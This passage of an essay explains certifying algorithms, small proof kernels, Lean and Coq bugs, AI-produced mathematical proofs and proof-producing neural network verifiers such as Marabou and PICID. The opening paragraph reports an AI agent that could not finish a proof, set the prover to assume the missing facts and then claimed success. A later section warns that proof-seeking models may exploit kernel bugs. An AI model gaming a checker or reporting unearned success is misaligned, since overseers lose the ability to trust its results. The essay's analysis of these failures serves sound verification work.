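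These figures aren't directly comparable to seL4's 20 person-years. For most of Philipp's modules, the proof only rules out run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, and doesn't establish that the module computes the correct result. In one case, an agent swapped two fields in the procedure for deriving encryption keys. The code passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields. It failed when Philipp connected it to an independent program and the first encrypted message came out wrong. Another agent couldn't complete a proof, so it set the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. Philipp caught this by reviewing the work.

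Agents still fail at harder tasks. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 43 software projects, giving them specifications and asking for both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, but it could not prove any specifications on the hardest ones. Agents could also submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

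Lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library written in Lean, may be the most instructive case. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, describes the work as autonomous, but *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (Liang, 2026) lists a human author, Kim Morrison, and about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months. The main theorem is that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it matters that lean-zip passed zlib's test suite too.

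For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had an AI agent run more than 105 million automatically generated tests on the library. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified code that reads ZIP archives.

It also found a serious fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, just as the squares did in the warhead example. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. The sum is a single line of code, and the fault was in every version of Lean up to that point.

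When AI does the proving, people's work shifts to reading specifications and keeping track of assumptions. These are shorter than the code and the proof, but people still miss things in them. The proof checker also has to be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a few lines that Lean, because of a bug, accepted as a valid proof of the theorem.

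## Can a small program check an answer it could not have found?

A proof checker can be small because it doesn't have to find the proof. Finding and checking can also be separated for many answers that aren't proofs. If a program outputs well-chosen evidence with each answer, a much simpler program can often confirm that the answer is right.

### Two colours or an odd cycle

A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs. The points might be pupils in a class, with a line between any two who refuse to be on the same team. Splitting the class into two teams then means giving each point one of two colours so that no line joins points of the same colour.

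A conventional program for this problem outputs yes or no. If it outputs no, the teacher can't tell whether the split is impossible or the program has a bug. Mehlhorn, in lecture slides called *Certifying Algorithms*, points out that a simple change to the standard method fixes this. The program then outputs a two-colouring if one exists, and otherwise an odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. It works like this:

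1. Colour one point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. For each point, record which neighbour led to it. If some points remain unreached, start again from one of them.
2. If no line joins two points of the same colour, output the colouring.
3. If a line does, follow the records back from both of its ends until the two trails meet. Output the loop made up of the two trails and the line.

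Suppose there are five pupils, and the lines are A–B, A–C, B–D, C–E and D–E. The program colours A red, B and C blue, and D and E red, but a line joins D and E. The trail from D leads back through B to A, and the trail from E leads back through C to A, so the program outputs the loop A, B, D, E, C. A loop found this way always has an odd number of lines. Colours alternate along each trail, and the two trails start at pupils of the same colour and meet at the same pupil, so their lengths are both even or both odd and add up to an even number. The line joining their starting points makes the total odd.

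In Python, one line is enough to check a colouring:

`len(set(colour.values())) <= 2 and all(colour[p] != colour[q] for p, q in lines)`

The first half confirms that there are at most two colours, and the second half that the two ends of every line differ. An odd cycle also takes one line:

`len(cycle) % 2 == 1 and all({cycle[i-1], cycle[i]} in lines for i in range(len(cycle)))`

This confirms that the loop has an odd number of points and that a line in the graph joins each point to the one before it. (Python counts the last point as the one before the first, which closes the loop.)

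The teacher also needs to see why an odd cycle makes a two-colouring impossible. Colours have to alternate around a cycle, so if a cycle of five lines starts at a red point, that point must also be blue when the fifth line returns to it.

Neither check searches for anything. If the main program has a bug, its evidence will fail the check, leaving the teacher with no answer rather than a wrong one. But the two lines must be correct, and it is easy to make mistakes in them. For example, without its first half, the colouring check would accept a class split into thirty teams.

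### What counts as a certificate

The evidence in this example is called a certificate, and a program that outputs one with every answer is called a certifying algorithm. Under the definition in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, the user inputs *x*, receives the output *y* and a certificate *w*, and checks, by hand or with a program, that *w* proves *y* is a correct output for *x*.

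In another set of slides, Mehlhorn states the conditions more formally. There must be a test W(*x*, *y*, *w*) that some *w* passes if and only if *y* is the right answer for *x*. It must be easy to understand why passing the test makes the answer right, which rules out a test that works for reasons only a specialist can follow. The test must also be trivial to carry out.

Mehlhorn traces the idea to al-Khwarizmi's check on multiplication. His examples also include the extended version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 391 and 299, it gives 23 along with the multipliers −3 and 4. A user can confirm that 23 divides both numbers and that 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23. Any number that divides both 391 and 299 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 23, so no common divisor can be larger than 23.

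Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made certification a design principle of LEDA, a large library of algorithms, in 1995. The checkers are so simple that researchers can prove them correct too. Rizkallah writes in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues did this for checkers from LEDA, but that the complex algorithms themselves are hard to verify in a reasonable time.

Mehlhorn knew of more than fifty certifying algorithms and argued that every deterministic program has a certifying counterpart. But the certificate may amount to a proof that the program is correct, and there is usually no such proof for a trained network.

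### Small kernels

For mathematics, the certificate is a formal proof. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began work on the proof-checking system Automath in 1967, wanted the checker to be small enough for a sceptic to understand. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion, which later researchers named after him, if it produces proofs that a simple, independent program can check, ideally one that a sceptical user could write. The rest of the system can be any size and does not have to be reliable.

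The part that checks is called the kernel, and it does very little. Suppose a proof shows that 2 + 2 = 4, where 2 means 1 + 1, 3 means 2 + 1 and 4 means 3 + 1. It rewrites 2 + 2 as 2 + (1 + 1), then as (2 + 1) + 1, then as 3 + 1, and finally as 4. The second rewriting uses the law *a* + (*b* + *c*) = (*a* + *b*) + *c*. To check it, the kernel puts 2 in place of *a* and 1 in place of *b* and *c*, and confirms that the result matches the proof, without having to work out which law to try next.

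Metamath goes furthest in keeping its checkers simple, since they do almost nothing but substitution. One of them has about 350 lines of Python. HOL Light's kernel has roughly 400 lines of OCaml, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. The rest of HOL Light is far larger, but OCaml lets code outside the kernel create theorems only by calling those rules. Lean's richer logic makes mathematics more convenient to write, but its kernel has several thousand lines of C++. A competent person could read the short Metamath checker and HOL Light's kernel in a day or so, but reading Lean's kernel would be a serious project.

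In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, which lets a computer check that a program from a stranger is safe before running it. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only the network packet it has been given. A short tool on the owner's machine reads the program's instructions and derives a formula that is true only if every instruction obeys the policy. The stranger supplies a proof of that formula, and a proof checker confirms it before the program runs.

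The owner doesn't need to know who wrote the program or watch it while it runs. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the formula changes. Either the proof no longer matches the formula and the checker rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. But the proof covers only the policy, so a program meant to block unwanted packets could be safe and still block the wrong ones.

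### Two hundred terabytes

The certificates for two-colouring are short whether the answer is yes or no. For many other problems, the certificate is much longer for one answer than for the other. In the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, the task is to colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards with two colours so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and the certificate is a list of colours that fits in under a kilobyte.

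The whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c². Nobody knows a short proof of this. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved it with a solver that ran on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the proof and check it.

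Each step in such a proof is tiny. The problem starts as a list of conditions, two for every triple. For the triple 3, 4 and 5, the conditions are that at least one number is red and at least one is blue. The solver derives new conditions from old ones. For example, if "3 is red or 5 is red" and "3 is blue or 5 is red" both hold, then 5 is red. The proof is complete when the conditions contradict each other.

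*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how researchers checked the proof. They produced it again in a more detailed form, which filled 389 terabytes, and ran it through a checker that had itself been formally verified. Solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof took 871, and checking all one million cases took 2,608.

Checking took about five times as long as finding, but the checker was easier to trust because it was much simpler than the solver and came with a proof of its own correctness. It never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. The result also depends on the original list of conditions correctly expressing the problem, but a person can read the short program that generates the list.

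### Proofs that nobody can survey

No one will ever read this 200-terabyte proof, and philosophers were arguing about whether that matters long before it existed. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking.

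The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this wasn't a proof in the traditional sense. He held that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, which means going through all of it and seeing that it works. Nobody had done that for the computer's part. People believed the theorem partly because a computer had produced a certain output, which Tymoczko regarded as experimental evidence. He compared relying on the computer to writing "Simon says" in a proof, in a community of mathematicians who accept anything a brilliant colleague named Simon tells them.

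In 2005 Georges Gonthier, with help from Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq, covering both the written argument and the computation. Gonthier wrote the program that checks the cases inside Coq and proved that it does what the argument requires. Readers now have to trust the definitions in the theorem's statement and Coq's kernel, which many other people use and examine, rather than software that Appel and Haken wrote for this one theorem.

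This answers only part of the objection. Nobody has surveyed the proof, and anyone who believes it still assumes that a physical machine ran properly. But people who survey a proof depend on their memory and attention, which also fail. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the same theorem that was short enough for anyone to survey, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake. So a formal proof seems to be better evidence than careful reading, even if it gives people less understanding of why the theorem is true.

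### Proofs by AI

Mathematicians now face something rather like Simon from Tymoczko's thought experiment. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results from an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof for each argument.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had settled whether smooth motion can break down under them. OpenAI released a written proof that it can, and a version in Lean. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

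Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, thinks the 17 hours a computer system took to formalise the 166-page paper deserve more attention. He estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 800 hours a page. His estimate rests on a guess that a research paper takes 20 times as much effort per page as a textbook, and comparing it with the 17 hours sets human labour against elapsed time on a computer system. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, formalising a proof now takes far less time than it did.

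On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to come. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, an index of the papers closest to computer science, marks the families that have a Lean proof with a badge. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

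A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae notes that his concern is with the proofs that have no Lean version.

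A kernel rejects a proof with a wrong sign, however many manuscripts arrive on the same day. When a result has no formal proof, specialists have to read the manuscript, and some manuscripts are hard to follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

### When the kernel is wrong

The bug that allowed a few lines of Lean to pass as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has precedents in other systems. Around 2015, researchers proved a contradiction in Coq, and from a contradiction it is possible to prove anything. To speed up large computations, Coq had a fast evaluator that stored the number of each case in a data type as a single byte. A byte has only 256 values, so in a type with too many cases, two different cases could get the same number.

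A mathematician trying to prove something true is unlikely to stumble on such a bug. A model is a harsher test of the kernel, especially if its makers train it to get proofs accepted and it makes thousands of attempts. If the kernel has a bug, the model might find it sooner than it finds a real proof.

One defence is to run every proof through a second checker, so that a false proof would have to exploit the same weakness in both programs to be accepted. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the C++ original. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. Others have since written checkers, and in 2026 the Lean project reported the launch of the Lean Kernel Arena, which compares them in public.

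The two checkers aren't fully independent. Carneiro wrote his in Lean, so it relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and a serious fault has already been found in the runtime. Both programs also implement the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, both would accept proofs of false statements. But a checker written in Lean can be the subject of Lean proofs, and Carneiro has started to prove that his does what the theory requires.

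### The right theorem, and the right proof

Even a perfect kernel only confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms. As with seL4, a person has to judge whether it is the right statement. For example, OpenAI published a Lean proof of an algebra exercise involving two functions, *f* and *g*. In the Lean Zulip chat archive, Bolton Bailey pointed out that one line of the statement had *f* where it should have had *g*. One of the people responsible agreed that this made the problem "much easier than the original one", although the proof was still valid for the statement as written. Student contractors had written the statements, and this wasn't their first mistake. Users of *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, are asked to report and fix errors like this.

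A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The written proof used the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, whereas *p*(0) is 1. The model returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

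Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. In one place, the written proof bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and it derives its bound differently. They say the Lean proof gives no assurance that the written proof is right, though they don't claim the written proof is wrong.

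Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs only the Lean version, provided that its statement is right. But mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and they will learn them from the paper, which no kernel has checked.

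### Answers without certificates

Most of what people ask of a language model has no formal statement. Even in mathematics, a proof in ordinary prose isn't a certificate in Mehlhorn's sense. When OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

Suppose someone asks a model whether to accept a job in another city. Nothing the model could attach to its answer would let a short program confirm it, because the test W(*x*, *y*, *w*) would have to specify what makes advice good for this person.

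For other requests, a small program can check only part of the answer. If a model plans a journey, a few lines of code can confirm that every train appears in the timetable, that the traveller has at least ten minutes for each change, and that the tickets cost less than the budget. If it writes an essay, a program can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the source. These checks are useful because models do make such mistakes and the code is easy to read. But a plan could pass every check and still make for an unpleasant trip, and an essay with accurate quotations can still misrepresent the people it quotes.

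A certificate covers only one answer, so knowing in advance how a network will behave requires a proof about the network itself that covers a range of inputs.

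## Can a small program certify how a network behaves on a range of inputs?

Two neurons are enough to show how neural network verification can cover every input in a range:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 2, and the claim is that *f*(*x*) never exceeds 1.5.

### Bounds and cases

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could have. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The second neuron's sum, *x* − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

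The upper bound of 2 is more than 1.5, so it neither proves nor refutes the claim. The output could be 2 only if *x* were 2 in the first neuron and no more than 1 in the second, which is impossible because both neurons receive the same *x*. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this.

The second method is to split the range at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on:

- If *x* is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is at most 1.
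- If *x* is at least 1, the second neuron outputs *x* − 1, so *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, so the claim holds. The proof works because it keeps *x* as a symbol and cancels it. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 when *x* is between 1 and 2.

A program can also avoid the split by replacing the second neuron with a straight line that is never above it. For any *x* and any *c* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least *c*(*x* − 1), so *f*(*x*) ≤ *x* − *c*(*x* − 1). The right-hand side is largest at *x* = 2, where it equals 2 − *c*. The proof fails with *c* = 0, which gives a bound of 2, but succeeds with any *c* from 0.5 to 1.

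In a large network, a verifier has to choose many such slopes. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, improves its choices step by step, much as training improves weights. Nobody needs to trust this search, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, even if a bad choice makes it loose. When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases.

### Why the cases multiply

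Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum through, or off, returning zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. With *n* neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

Many combinations of on and off neurons may be impossible. If *n* neurons all take the same single input and switch on at different points, they divide its range into only *n* + 1 pieces, each with one combination. But if each neuron takes its own input, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, all 2ⁿ combinations occur. A verifier could still analyze the neurons one at a time if the network only added their outputs, but not once later neurons mix those outputs and apply ReLU again.

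In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method that worked for every network would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Verification is this hard because neurons can express logic. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. So one neuron can represent a condition such as "3 is red or 5 is red", and a last neuron can count how many conditions hold. A few extra neurons deal with inputs between 0 and 1. The Pythagorean triples problem, whose proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, can therefore be written as a question about a network far smaller than GPT-2.

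Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. It has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each of a network's 300 neurons can be on or off, which allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can still answer many questions about these networks, because bounds often show that a neuron stays on, or stays off, throughout the input range. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, which trained networks usually aren't, but it is a good reason to expect that any verifier will fail on some modest-looking networks.

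### How a sound method gives a wrong answer

The methods above are sound in theory, but the large programs that implement them sometimes give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gets 16,777,216. Suppose a neuron computes 16,777,216 + *x* − 16,777,216, with *x* between 0 and 1. A verifier that adds from left to right will find that the result is always 0, but the network will output *x* if it subtracts first. Few real networks have such large weights, but rounding still causes smaller errors, and a small error matters when a claim is only just true or only just false.

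VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input.

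Rounding errors affect even this test. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it broke the property within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, only a counterexample that broke the property without any tolerance could be used against another tool's proof, but one that missed by up to 0.0001 in the output still earned full points. The organisers call this a compromise, because their reference run of the network also rounds.

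The entrants also show how hard it is to find a verifier that a person could read. SuperSimple, which came ninth out of thirteen, is deliberately minimal, but it uses the auto_LiRPA library to compute its bounds. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes several such libraries, including auto_LiRPA, as extensive and complex. SobolBox, which came twelfth, sometimes reports that a property holds because its samples and searches found no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Two researchers had an AI system, Claude Code, write the second-placed tool, vibecheck, over two months. It may be no less reliable than its rivals, but second place is weak evidence that its code has no bugs.

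### A proof made of multipliers

The remedy is the one mathematicians use with a large solver: the verifier outputs a proof, and a much smaller program checks it.

When a property fails, the proof is a counterexample, which anyone can run through the network. When it holds, the proof has to cover every case. Take the claim about *f* again, and write *r* for the second neuron's output and *y* for the network's. On the range from 0 to 2 the first neuron's output is just *x*, so

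*x* − *r* − *y* = 0.

Suppose some input gave an output of 1.5 or more. The proof splits on the second neuron and derives a contradiction in each case.

1. If the neuron is off, *x* is at most 1 and *r* is 0. The left-hand side of the equation is then at most 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it can't be 0.
2. If the neuron is on, there is a second equation, *r* − *x* + 1 = 0. Adding it to the first gives 1 − *y* = 0. But 1 − *y* is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so again it can't be 0.

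The proof is a tree with one branching point and two leaves. Each leaf needs only a short list of numbers by which to multiply the equations before adding them up. Here the list is 1 for the first leaf, and 1 and 1 for the second. For a real network, there is one multiplier for each equation, and it can be any number, including a negative one.

By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, some list of multipliers proves that there is none. Finding the multipliers takes a linear programming solver, which is sophisticated software. A program can check them by multiplying the equations by them, adding the results, substituting the highest or lowest permitted value of each variable, and testing whether the total is below zero. It must also confirm that whenever the proof splits into cases on a neuron, the cases cover both of the neuron's states.

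Real proofs also contain lemmas, which record the tighter bounds that verifiers work out along the way to save time. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, the sum that went into it is also at most 5. Each lemma comes with its own multipliers and one of a few fixed rules about ReLU.

### Checking the checker

Marabou, a verifier developed by Katz's group and others, was the first of its kind to output such proofs. Its original proof checker was written in C++. Komendantskaya (2025) explains in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that this left open whether the checker's code was correct and whether its floating-point arithmetic was precise enough. Remi Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that it is correct. According to Komendantskaya, it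 was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

The Imandra checker only handles small networks because it doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers take, according to Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) in *PICID*. Their compromise is PICID, a verifier built on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format that other kinds of solver also use. An independent program called Carcara checks the proofs. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it uses exact arithmetic, has far less code than PICID, and wasn't written for this one verifier.

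PICID also uses its proofs to speed up the search. Suppose the verifier reaches a contradiction after fixing the states of 40 neurons. The multipliers at that leaf show which of those states the contradiction depends on. If it depends only on neuron 7 being on and neuron 31 being off, the verifier records that these two states can't occur together and skips every other case that contains both. This rules out a quarter of all combinations of neuron states. With this method and 16 processor cores running in parallel, PICID was on average 4 to 10 times faster at proving properties than the older version of Marabou.

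Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of networks, with these results for the parallel version:

| Networks | Neurons in each | Questions | Violations found | Properties proved | Proofs Carcara confirmed | Average time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 180 | 45 | 110 | 98 | 17 minutes |
| Control systems (CERSYVE) | 64 to 198 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 71 seconds |
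| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 128 | 1,080 | 632 | 263 | 216 | 4 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 512 to 1,024 | 540 | 54 | 215 | 207 | 4 minutes |

Most of the proofs missing from the last two rows were never produced, because PICID settled 54 questions during preprocessing, which its proofs don't cover. Another twelve proofs, nearly all for ACAS Xu, exceeded the time or memory limits. Over 99% of the proofs that Carcara finished checking were valid.

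Carcara rejected two proofs outright for the control-system networks. In another case, PICID wrongly reported that a property held. Its proof contained a "hole", a step that PICID had marked as unproved because its own test of the multipliers had failed. A user who insisted on a complete proof would not have been misled by the verdict. The hole also showed which cases had probably gone wrong.

The fastest verification methods are often the hardest to turn into simple proofs. NeuralSAT, for example, is a faster verifier than PICID, but its proofs are harder to check. It answered all 180 ACAS Xu questions and took 76 seconds on average to prove a property, compared with about 10 minutes for PICID. It reported that 135 properties held but produced proofs for only 80 of them. Its checker confirmed 58 of those proofs, and checking took 47 minutes on average. NeuralSAT's proofs leave out more detail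 than PICID's, so checking them requires solving further optimisation problems with a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic.

### Making the proofs smaller

Proofs from the older version of Marabou for ACAS Xu networks contained an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers each, counting both leaves and lemmas. Many of the lemmas were not needed, because the verifier recorded every lemma before it was known whether the proof would use it.

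In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove unneeded lemmas in two steps. First they work backwards from each leaf and keep only the lemmas that it uses, directly or through other lemmas. Then they look for lemmas they can remove while keeping the total in each contradiction below zero. In the example above, both contradictions had a total of −0.5. If a lemma had lowered one of those totals by 0.3, the total without it would be −0.2, which is still below zero, so the lemma could be removed.

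This cut the average ACAS Xu proof to about 53,000 lists, and the average time to check it from 66 seconds to 8. Verification itself took about 11% longer. For an image classifier with seven layers of 250 neurons, the average checking time fell from 27 minutes to under 5. Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more often. The original version ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu questions. With the first step alone, it never ran out of memory, although it ran out of time on 29 questions.

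Another approach is to prove the desired property for a smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) build one by merging neurons whose outputs fall in similar ranges. If two neurons always output something between 0.4 and 0.5, the smaller network can drop both and carry that interval forward instead of an exact value, so its output is also an interval. The complete proof shows that this interval always contains the original network's output and that the smaller network has the property. If the interval is too wide, the verifier restores some detail and tries again. This should give shorter proofs, but it is work in progress, and the paper reports no experiments.

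### Proving the rules once

Each of these proofs covers a single verdict, so a new question requires a new proof. The alternative is to prove once that the verifier's rules are sound for every network.

Singh and colleagues do this for the mathematics but not the code. They write the rules in a small special-purpose language, in which DeepPoly, a widely used method based on linear bounds, takes 20 lines. A tool called ProveSound then checks each rule against a symbolic network that represents any real network up to a maximum layer size. The rules they verified include the one from the worked example, which allows any slope between 0 and 1 in the lower bound for ReLU. ProveSound also detected errors they had planted in the rules.

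Rules for simple operations such as ReLU usually take a few seconds to check. The rule for weighted sums is harder, and took about 15 minutes for DeepPoly with layers of up to 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues went up to layers of 8,192 neurons, which can have over 64 million weights each, and there is no limit on the number of layers.

That is a far larger scale than any proof tree has reached, but the guarantee is weaker. A person can audit the 20 lines, but in practice people run a library such as auto_LiRPA, which may not match them. ProveSound also assumes exact arithmetic, so it wouldn't detect a rounding error. It also relies on Z3, a general-purpose solver that is itself a large program.

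Some researchers have written an entire verifier in Coq and proved the code correct. According to Isac and colleagues' paper on PICID, the verifier can only handle networks with a few neurons.

A valid proof tree still leaves some things to trust, mostly in how the network and the property are written down and translated. A program has to turn the network's file into equations, and in PICID's case that step is unproven. The file format must also be trusted. ONNX, the standard format for networks, has no formal definition of what its operations mean. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematics. The standard language for properties was almost as loosely defined until 2026, when a new version added a formal grammar. Before that, each tool had its own rules for which files were valid.

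### Which properties people can prove

The most common property to certify is local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust around a particular image if no small change to that image changes the classifier's answer. An image of a handwritten digit might have 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the property might allow every pixel to change by up to 0.01. A proof then covers infinitely many images, including any that an attacker could make within those limits.

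But the guarantee covers only inputs close to one image, so each new image needs its own proof. It also doesn't mean that the network's answer is right. A network that mistakes a 7 for a 1 still counts as robust around that image if it gives the same wrong answer for every input in the range.

Other properties compare outputs with each other or with a known rule. Cordeiro and colleagues list the equivalence of two networks, which is useful when one is a version of the other compressed to save memory, and global robustness, which covers all inputs rather than only those near a given input. The requirements on ACAS Xu are a third kind, which depends on what the inputs mean. Engineers could write them down because each of the five inputs is a physical measurement.

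Properties like these can contribute to a proof about a larger machine. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car that follows another at a safe distance, with a network controlling its speed. The proof needs only one inequality about the network, that it always brakes at least as hard as some fixed rate under stated conditions, and a verifier can prove this. Someone must then prove that the surrounding code converts the sensor readings correctly and that braking at this rate prevents a collision.

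For most of what people want from a network, nobody has such an inequality.

### How far this is from a language model

VNN-COMP grew between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 questions, and α,β-CROWN came first.

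The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest is VGGNet16, an image classifier about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the organisers set 18 questions about it. Its inclusion shows that the tools can attempt a network of that size, but not that they can answer any question about it. The number of weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. One benchmark has networks of up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the range of inputs into small pieces instead of splitting on neurons.

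The benchmark closest to language uses a much smaller network, a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights. Its input is 30 numbers that another program computes from the sentence. A proof covers a region of possible inputs, and it isn't obvious which sentences, if any, produce numbers in that region. The competition's two image classifiers based on the Transformer, the design behind language models, have about 70,000 weights each.

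Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about 200 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Even ACAS Xu networks are still hard for the verifiers that output detailed proofs. Faster computers wouldn't make the proofs described above work for a Transformer, because it multiplies activations by one another, so fixing which neurons are on doesn't turn it into a linear formula. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can still put linear bounds around these operations, but the bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

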